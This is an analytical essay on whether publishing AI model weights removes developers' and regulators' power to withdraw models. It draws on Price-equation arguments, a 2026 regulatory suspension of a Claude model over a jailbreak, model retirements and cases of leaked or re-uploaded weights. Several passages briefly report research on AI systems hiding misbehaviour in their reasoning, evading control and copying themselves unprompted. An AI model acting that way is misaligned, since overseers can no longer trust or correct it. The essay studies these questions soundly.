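# Open-weight release and the loss of deliberate selection over AI models

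## How deployment selects among AI models

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough processors can run the model and get answers from it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of the licence terms or how much the developer reveals about the training data. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and a few partners, and everyone else sends requests over the internet to machines those firms control.

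Not all AI models stay in use. Developers retire old ones, regulators forbid some, large buyers turn others down, and the next generation usually builds on the models that did well. This sorting is called deployment-based selection. Deliberate selection is the part that identifiable actors (developers, regulators, organised buyers) carry out on purpose. A filter is any rule or actor that keeps some models out of use because of their traits. The argument that open-weight models escape deliberate selection starts from the fact that no single actor can take a model out of service once its developer has published the weights.

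### When natural selection applies

The term "selection" comes from evolutionary biology and might be only a metaphor when applied to AI models. To examine this, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes. Individuals in a population must differ in their traits (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they came from (inheritance, or "retention" in Hendrycks's wording), and individuals with different traits must propagate at different rates (differential reproduction, or "differential fitness").

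AI models meet these conditions fairly easily. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so developers make many models and adapt them in different directions. Engineers customise earlier versions, and even when they train a new model from scratch, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Successful models propagate because suppliers keep improving products that sell and competitors imitate them. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft issued the final version in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

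The test is lenient, though. Hendrycks counts any influence of one generation on the next as retention, even without exact copying, and it is hard to think of a technology that would fail on those terms. Meeting the conditions therefore shows that some selection acts on AI models, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours. Hendrycks argues that it will favour selfish agents, a conclusion that depends on further premises about competition between future AI systems.

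The Price equation, which Hendrycks treats as the central equation for the evolution of traits, gives a way to state the amount:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is the value of some trait in a model, w is the number of successors people build from that model, Δz is the difference in the trait between the model and its successors, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures selection, and it is large when models with more of the trait get more successors. The other term covers changes in the trait between a model and its successors, for instance because a developer retrained the model.

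In an invented example, two models are in service. One refuses 90% of harmful requests and the other refuses 10%, so the average is 50%. Developers build one successor from the cautious model and three from the other, and every successor behaves like its parent. The average in the new generation is 30%, even though nobody made any model less cautious. If a regulator instead withdraws the less cautious model before anyone builds on it, that model has no successors, so its w is zero and the average rises to 90%. Deliberate selection, in these terms, is the power to set w by decision. A regulator who cannot reduce w to zero can only try to make it smaller.

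### What the individuals are, and how one model comes from another

Applying the equation requires choosing what to count. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, counts whole trained models and their lineages, which people copy, modify, deploy, keep or abandon. The paper treats a trained model with frozen weights as the organism, and changes in architecture, data or later training as mutations.

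Reproduction can take several routes:

- Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, which shifts its weights. A cheaper variant leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, an adapter.
- Compression stores the weights at lower numerical precision, or drops some of them, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them.
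- Distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first.

Fine-tuning, compressing or merging models requires their weights. A model made in one of these ways, or by adding an adapter, is a derivative of the original. Distillation passes on a model's behaviour rather than its weights and can work from outputs alone, so a rival can distil a closed model without access to its weights.

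Training also involves a sort of selection, since the training algorithm keeps adjustments that reduce the model's errors, but it changes the weights of one model. Selection in deployment changes which models people run and build on, without altering their weights. Dalla Riva treats training as development, like the growth of a single organism, and distinguishes it from the process that acts on the population of models.

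A small experiment of his shows that training and selection can act on different things. He trained a population of tiny language models only to predict the next piece of text in source code written in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. The models differed in how much of their training code still had its brackets. He then scored each model on whether it predicted properly bracketed code better than code with scrambled brackets, which was never a training task. Models with better scores were more likely to become parents of the next generation, and offspring inherited their parent's share of bracketed code with small changes. Over 25 generations, the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Training never rewarded a higher share, so the rise came from the choice of parents.

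It is doubtful how far this applies to ChatGPT and its rivals. Dalla Riva acknowledges that his assumptions fit his laboratory populations better than commercial markets. The mathematics does not hold if a model's success depends heavily on which other models are present, if the tasks people bring change quickly, or if engineers change the goal instead of only speeding up the search for it. All three conditions seem common in the industry. He also equates fitness with performance on tasks, but developers and governments have withdrawn real models for other reasons.

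### A regulator switches off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that same day. American users therefore also lost access to a product that the company described as deployed to hundreds of millions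 of people.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order took a product off the market, but its capability remained available in other models. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected that the government had acted without a transparent statutory process and on the basis of a narrow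 finding.

On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The restored service included a new classifier that Anthropic had trained in the meantime, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes the other terms, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

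The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major instance of the United States using export control law directly against AI models rather than chips. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch" in Washington's hands. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full public release at the US government's request.

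### A developer retires GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it chose to remove GPT-4o, an older but popular model, from ChatGPT. Users found the new model cold, and Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that the backlash forced the company to bring GPT-4o back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

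On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. A #Keep4o campaign also spread on social media, but this time the company went ahead. Small also mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that name the model.

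That percentage may understate demand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers after the August protests. If the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of the people counted could not choose GPT-4o, and the figure is low partly because OpenAI had limited access to subscribers.

The retirement was also less complete than the protests might suggest. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and that the model would remain available through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also credits feedback from GPT-4o's admirers with shaping the personality of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

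### Serving costs

Most AI models are retired without anyone petitioning to keep them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping models available, which grow roughly in line with the number of models served. An available model needs processors with its weights loaded even when few requests arrive, so a little-used model costs more per answer than a busy one and takes up capacity that could go to a new release. Unpopular models are therefore the natural ones to drop, even if nobody objects to anything they do.

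The resulting turnover is quick. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4.1, whose version name carries the date 5 August 2025, was retired on 5 August 2026. Going by version dates, every Claude 3 and Claude 4 model that Anthropic has retired lasted between one year and a little over two years.

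Cost may still leave developers some choice about which old models to keep available. In the comments on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how the cost explanation fits with OpenAI offering roughly a hundred models through its API. Both can be true, because a cost that rises linearly can still be affordable. But then the number of old models in service depends on how much a developer is willing to spend, and Anthropic's commitments don't specify an amount. Anthropic has already made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept the model available to paying subscribers, partly because so many users and researchers were fond of it. The developer of a closed model decides how to respond to market pressure, and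 can keep the model available despite it.

The developer can also bring back a retired model if it has kept the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, expressly so that it can offer old models again.

In each of these cases, the people who wanted to keep using a model had no copy to run. Developers did not always run every machine themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, and Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models. But these are a few known firms under contract with the developer, and access through their clouds stopped in June along with the rest. The US government needed to reach only one company to cut off everyone's access to Fable 5. The 21,000 people who signed the GPT-4o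 petition also had a single company to appeal to.

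## The argument that publishing weights escapes selection

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o, and Washington could suspend Fable 5, because only a few firms held the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone else the means to keep the model running. The argument that open-weight models escape deliberate selection has five premises:

1. Developers, regulators and organised buyers select among models by controlling access to them.
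2. Publishing a model's weights ends that control.
3. Copies survive when the developer or a hosting site withdraws the model.
4. People use the surviving copies.
5. The copies in use shape later models, because people build on them.

If all five hold, traits that the selectors reject stay in the population of AI models.

Premise 1 is a simplification, because a law that punishes people for running a model can select against it without removing anyone's access to the file. Still, removing access is the quickest way to select against a model, since it affects every user at once and nobody has to find them first.

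Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list among the distinctive properties of open models that developers can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. They add that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring through companies that host open models for customers, since those companies know which models they run. Licence terms do little to restore control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Premise 2 also covers closed models whose weights escape by accident or theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 reportedly leaked before the company released it.

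### Existence, use and descent

The first two premises are about control, and by themselves they imply nothing about whether a model persists. The remaining premises concern three ways for a model to persist: existence, where somebody stores a copy (premise 3); use, where somebody runs copies (premise 4); and descent, where later models derive from it (premise 5).

Open models differ from closed ones in who can decide to run them, not in whether they exist. The retired models whose weights Anthropic preserves still exist, just as models on a download site do.

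Use matters most to people worried about present harm, because a model that nobody runs can't help with a cyberattack, while people worried about how the population of models changes over time care more about descent. A model can be popular for years without anyone building on it, and a model that people no longer run can have many descendants. Evidence that a model persists in one way, such as a surviving file, therefore doesn't show that it persists in another, such as use.

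### What open models escape from

A model that escapes deliberate selection is still subject to selection. People who download models choose among them on price, speed, quality and how often the model refuses a request, and a published model that nobody wants has no successors. In the terms of the Price equation, people still determine every model's w, its number of successors. But they choose individually, and no developer or regulator can set w to zero on everyone's behalf.

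Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) draw a related distinction in *Reply to Boudry*, between the human-controlled "breeding" of AI systems and an "ecosystem" in which systems replicate with heritable variation and nobody is in control. Boudry had agreed in the commentary "Domesticated, not feral" that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but thought that they overstated how close it was. *Reply to Boudry* responds that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but concedes that this is not yet a consequence of evolution.

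By this standard, open-weight models are still domesticated, because somebody normally has to decide to run or retrain each copy. But publishing the weights increases the number of breeders. A farmer can cull a line from her own herd but not from the herds of people who bought her animals, who may be breeding for different traits.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators can't govern by the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For open-weight models, it would help to measure the share of a model's use that a filter reaches and how fast the remaining use grows or shrinks.

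### A filter with partial coverage

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let a model's total use before any intervention be 1. A filter then ends all use in the channels it covers, for instance the large cloud companies and download sites. Coverage, c, is the share of use that passed through those channels. Outside them, use changes by a factor g in each period. After t periods, total use is

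U(t) = (1 − c) × gᵗ

Suppose coverage is 80%, so use immediately drops to 20% of its old level, an apparent success. If use outside the filter then grows by 20% per period, it regains the old level after about nine periods, since 0.2 × 1.2⁹ ≈ 1.03. If it instead shrinks by 10% per period, it is at about 8% of the old level after nine periods and still falling. Coverage is the same in both cases, so escape matters only where demand outside the filter sustains itself.

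The time to full recovery is ln(1/(1 − c)) / ln g, so raising coverage delays recovery less than one might expect. With g at 1.2, raising coverage from 80% to 95% delays recovery from about nine periods to about sixteen, and 99% coverage delays it to about twenty-five. Keeping coverage at 80% and cutting growth from 1.2 to 1.05 delays it to thirty-three. A filter can therefore delay recovery more by making the remaining channels slow, costly or unpleasant to use than by closing a few more of them.

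In reality the two quantities affect each other. Some users who lose access will look for another route. If a quarter of them succeed immediately, use restarts from 0.4 and recovers in about five periods. Coverage probably also varies with the model. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US Commerce Department agency, predicts that large and heavily used models will rely more on commercial data centres than small ones do. A filter could therefore cover more of their use.

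Newer models are usually better and people move to them, which is also a reason to expect g to fall below 1 eventually for almost any model. A withdrawn model keeps its users in the long run only if it offers something its successors don't, which might be the trait that got it withdrawn.

Similarly, public copies of a withdrawn model's files multiply if each one leads, on average, to more than one re-upload before a host removes it. That average is the rate of re-uploading times the time a copy stays online. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a copy prompts one re-upload every ten weeks. If hosts take twenty weeks to find and remove it, each copy leads to two others and the model spreads. If they take five weeks, each leads to half a copy on average, and a hundred copies lead to only about a hundred more before the re-uploading stops. Hosts can therefore stop the spread without finding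 every copy, provided they are quick. But they can only remove public copies. A file on a private disk can last without being re-uploaded, and its owner can upload it again years later.

### Whether the lost filter favoured safety

The five premises don't include the claim that selectors reject dangerous traits. People who use the argument as a safety warning also need to assume that deliberate selection was already favouring safe models.

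This argument is open to doubt because firms and buyers select for revenue, and developers retire models over low use and serving costs. If their reasons for dropping a model are unrelated to how readily it refuses harmful requests, the covariance between refusals and successors is about zero, and losing this selection leaves average caution roughly unchanged.

Hendrycks goes further and argues from the history of the field that competition has been eroding safety all along. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, its far stronger successor in the 2010s, learned by playing against itself, and large language models have picked up abilities that their developers did not plan or foresee. At each step, he argues, developers gave up transparency and control for performance. But these examples concern how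 well people can inspect a system, and a system that is hard to inspect may still behave well. They are weak evidence about whether today's developers and buyers prefer models that refuse harmful requests.

Even people who try to select for safety may end up selecting for something else. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which AI systems can either help people, which reduces their own replication, or put everything into replicating. Humans restrict the systems they judge to be putting everything into replicating. When that judgement is imperfect, strong penalties can favour systems that merely look helpful or that evade control. Selection favours genuine compliance only if the penalties are strong enough to deter systems from pursuing replication alone, but not so strong that faking or evasion becomes more advantageous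 than complying. As a real example, the paper cites work by Baker and colleagues, who found that reasoning models under strong pressure not to show misbehaviour in their written reasoning learned to hide it instead of stopping. Müller and colleagues raise a similar concern about breeders, who must judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure.

However, the same mathematical model gives some support to the worry about publication. In the model, alignment that humans have established through control gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way. Lo and Zhao have restoration in mind as the reward. Copies of an AI system share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together, and humans then choose which systems to bring back. If people preferentially restore the helpful ones, being helpful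 insures a system against such failures. But if people direct their help with less than a minimum accuracy, natural selection favours no alignment at all. Publishing weights would plausibly lower that accuracy, because anyone with a copy can bring a model back for any reason. This is an extrapolation from an abstract model, and it's unclear how close real markets are to the threshold.

A simpler reply to the objection is that selectors who usually follow revenue can still respond to a danger they notice. After the suspension, Anthropic could impose its new classifier on every user of Fable 5. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have published a safer version, but nobody with the old one would have had to switch. Publishing weights removes the selectors' ability to intervene, whether or not they were using it well.

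But a government could use that ability against a cautious model as easily as against a reckless one. Kapoor and his co-authors see it as a benefit that open models let more people define acceptable behaviour, which the developer of a closed model decides alone. How much publishing weights reduces safety therefore depends partly on what the selectors would have chosen and partly on what users beyond their reach prefer. If those users favour models that refuse less, the models in use will refuse less on average.

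### Marginal risk

Suppose that the selectors do reject a dangerous model. Its survival still matters little if people can do the same harm with something else. Kapoor and colleagues accordingly propose to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what closed models and older technologies such as web search already allow. Their assessment has six steps:

1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
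2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They conclude that none of the six by itself showed an added risk from open models, not that the studies were wrong.

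Kapoor and his co-authors also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had free tools for the job, no one was known to have used an open model for it maliciously, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, run many of these models on a laptop or phone, and easily get around the guardrails. They thought it infeasible to stop the spread of the general-purpose image models, but feasible to crack down on derivatives made specifically to produce such images.

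The conclusion about vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and assumes that defenders will continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers do. By June 2026, the US government had suspended Fable 5, a closed model, because of the same capability. Anthropic argued in its defence that weaker models had the capability too, which is an argument from marginal risk.

NTIA uses a stricter test. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk is greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies, and greater for future open models than for those already public. The last condition makes sense for policy because restrictions can do little about models already released, but it also lets the baseline rise with every release. Ten releases that each raised a dangerous capability by 5% over the best model already available would together raise it by about 63%,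 though each would add little on its own. NTIA itself warns against concluding that an unsafe open model is fine to distribute because equally unsafe systems exist.

OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), gives more weight than the company had in earlier releases to the harm a model adds beyond existing technology, because no meaningful intervention would be possible after release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one of the study's tests, which covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. By the standard of marginal risk, the release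 added little. But the best models on that test were within five points of the estimated level of human experts, and a comparison among models can't show whether the models' level of ability is acceptable.

Another difficulty is that selection can remove closed models from the baseline. If a regulator withdraws a closed model six months after a comparable open one is released, the open model's marginal risk rises even though the model itself has not changed. The open model may also become more dangerous after the comparison, since users can fine-tune away its protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that a baseline comparison at release does not settle how much harm could follow downstream.

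None of this shows that the marginal risk is large. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that most research doesn't evaluate this. The objection doesn't refute any of the five premises, but it makes their conclusion less important wherever a substitute is easy to get. Anyone who wants to restrict a particular model must therefore say what people could do with it that they couldn't do otherwise.

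### The open letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's answer

These disagreements became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese labs releasing such models, and that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train Kimi K3.

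On 24 July a coalition published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the coalition as led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories at first, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI was a late addition, and a slightly surprising one, because two days before the letter Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it with Anthropic on the other side.

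The letter concedes premise 2, acknowledging that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It argues that the benefits of openness outweigh this loss of control. More people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Its main analogy is open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security.

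The analogy is weaker for safeguards than for ordinary bugs. A security hole usually hurts the company running the software, so the company has a reason to install the fix. Someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to install a version that refuses. Extra testers will find more flaws in a published model, and the developer can correct them in the next one, but people who don't want the corrections can keep using the old model.

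Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. But he wanted mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" before release, along with limits on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the reverse, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years even in the best case.

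Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out those processors, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that entrench the largest companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

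The substantive disagreement is about timing. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable policy for a closed model, which selectors can withdraw at the first signs of harm, but they can't withdraw an open one. NTIA warned in 2024 that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might arise only after release. It nevertheless found too little evidence at the time either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended monitoring. One indicator it suggested was the capabilities of the leading closed models, since open models are likely to have similar ones within months or years. Regulators who followed this advice would get some warning without having to wait for an open model to cause harm.

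Testing before release can show what a model is able to do, but whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on how quickly each side puts the model to use. Testing also works only on developers who submit to it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government taking part. He thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, because preventing their spread is in China's interest too.

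## Whether copies survive a withdrawal

A developer that regrets publishing a model can delete its own download page, and governments and hosting sites can block other ways to get the model. Premise 3 of the argument is that copies survive these measures. Five well-known cases fit the premise, although not everyone involved was trying to make the model unavailable.

| Model | Kind of case | Who acted | What they closed | What stayed open |
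|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Leak | Meta, March 2023 | Pages on GitHub | File sharing between users, private copies |
| WizardLM-2 | Developer withdrawal | Microsoft, April 2024 | Its own download pages | Re-uploads, a commercial host |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Developer withdrawal | Runway, August 2024 | Its own download page | Re-uploads on the same site |
| DeepSeek's models | Regulatory block | Italy's data protection authority, January 2025 | The chatbot service in Italy | The weights |
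| Gemma | Partial developer withdrawal | Google, around 1 November 2025 | A web page for trying the model | The API and the weights |

### Meta's pursuit of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers and public bodies who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The model came in four sizes, from about 7 to 65 billion weights. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent lets people's computers pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so no central server has to store it. Users promptly put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models.

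Meta could act against the websites. Vice reported that Meta had requested the takedown of one user's LLaMA repository. On 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta sent GitHub a copyright infringement notice. GitHub (2023) applied the notice to an entire network of 403 repositories, consisting of the original and other users' copies of it. Meta's complaint covered helping people download the model as well as hosting it, so many of the 403 may not have contained any weights.

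The notice worked because GitHub is a company that receives legal letters and complies with them. Nobody does this for BitTorrent, and Meta didn't know who had the files on their own disks.

### Microsoft, Runway and Google withdraw their own models

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, which they presented as one of the most powerful open models of the time. They deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. According to a report by The Information, excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), an internal board must approve every Microsoft model before publication. The researchers promised to run the test and release the model again.

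By then several people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, and 404 Media concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, had also put WizardLM-2 into service under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". In the post that mentions Microsoft's withdrawal, OctoAI still invites readers to try the model. A few hours online were therefore enough for copies to survive the withdrawal, at least for a release that many people were watching.

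Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had been public for much longer when Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and one of them, David Thiel, was urging developers to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway instead called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

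Copies appeared on the same site. hyliu's *sd1.5backup*, a 15.2 GB archive, dates from about the time of the removal. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* introduces a mirror of the deleted page, and ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is labeled an archival re-upload. Both were still online in the summer of 2026, nearly two years after the removal. When aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the old address returned an error, another user gave the address of a repository with the same content.

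Runway's removal of the model mostly caused inconvenience. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) counted 3,038 references on Hugging Face to the address that no longer worked. Programs that fetched the model from there would have failed until somebody changed a line of code.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma, a family of open-weight models, was narrower. Google removed Gemma only from AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained in autumn 2025 that the model had invented a defamatory claim about her. VentureBeat dates the announcement to 31 October. Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* quotes a post in which Google explained that people who weren't developers had been asking the model factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, according to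 Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). The weights also stayed available for download.

In a letter to Google's chief executive on 19 November, Senator Blackburn (2025) wrote that removing the model from AI Studio was not a sufficient remedy when it had been "downloaded by more than 200 million people". That number probably counts downloads, and many users download more than once. Her office repeated her demand that AI companies shut models down until they can control them. Google could have shut the model down only in AI Studio and the API.

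### Italy blocks DeepSeek's service

The Chinese company DeepSeek runs a chatbot and publishes the weights of models such as R1. In January 2025, when its app topped the download charts, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it handled personal data. ANSA's *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the app then disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In a legal commentary, Romano says DeepSeek removed the app itself and that people who had already registered could still use the service.

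DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and, on 30 January, ordered DeepSeek to immediately limit its processing of Italian users' data (Garante, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The order (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025) identifies two DeepSeek companies, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, as the operators of the service.

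This is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it may look, because the Garante wasn't trying to get rid of the weights. An Italian firm that runs R1 on its own computers sends no data to China, so the authority's complaint would not apply to it. The case does show that a regulator that acts against a service leaves the published model alone. DeepSeek also continued to develop R1, and Özcan and colleagues describe a major update later that year.

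### Deletions that nobody reported

WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 made the news because many people cared about them, which is also why so many people kept copies. When a little-known model disappears and nobody has saved it, the loss usually goes unreported. We therefore can't judge how often copies survive from the famous cases. To find out, one would list every model on a hosting site, wait for some to disappear, and then look for copies of those.

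Horwitz and colleagues counted some of the deleted models on Hugging Face while mapping which models there derive from which. Of the 33,870 source models they identified (models that others derive from), 1,612, or about 4.8%, had been deleted. They could detect these deletions because surviving derivatives still named the missing parent. But fewer than 30% of the models on the site name a parent, and a deleted model without derivatives would not show up in this count. Somebody once had a copy of each of the 1,612, since they all have derivatives.

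Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) give a much lower figure in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. Of 52,227 language models, 95 (0.2%) became inaccessible during their study. Their figure covers only the months of data collection, whereas Horwitz's includes every deletion up to 2025. Their sample also left out models that don't name the model they started from, which are probably less well maintained. They advise hosting sites to stop people from deleting published models. That would help researchers, but it would also prevent developers from closing the one channel that Microsoft and Runway were able to close.

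Both studies count deleted models but not how many of them survive elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) describes an older dataset that could be the starting list for such a count, a snapshot of 63,182 Hugging Face packages taken in August 2022. The snapshot takes up only about 20 GB, hardly more than the archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, so it can contain very few of the weights and can't serve as a backup. But researchers could check which of the packages have since disappeared and search for identical files elsewhere.

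There are reasons to expect that such a study would find surviving copies of popular models. Horwitz and colleagues note that users often download a popular model and upload it again unchanged, so copies may exist before anyone thinks of withdrawing the original. They also mention a method that can recover a missing model's weights from the models people made from it. Whether copies of obscure models survive is less clear. The image-model site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models under its own rules, and 404 Media found that users had moved some of its models to Hugging Face, but these could be a small fraction.

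This bias is serious for a historian who wants to know what was lost. It matters less to a regulator, who mostly wants to withdraw models that people have noticed, because the famous cases are a fair guide to those. But they are a poor guide to specialised derivatives, which can be harmful even with very few users.

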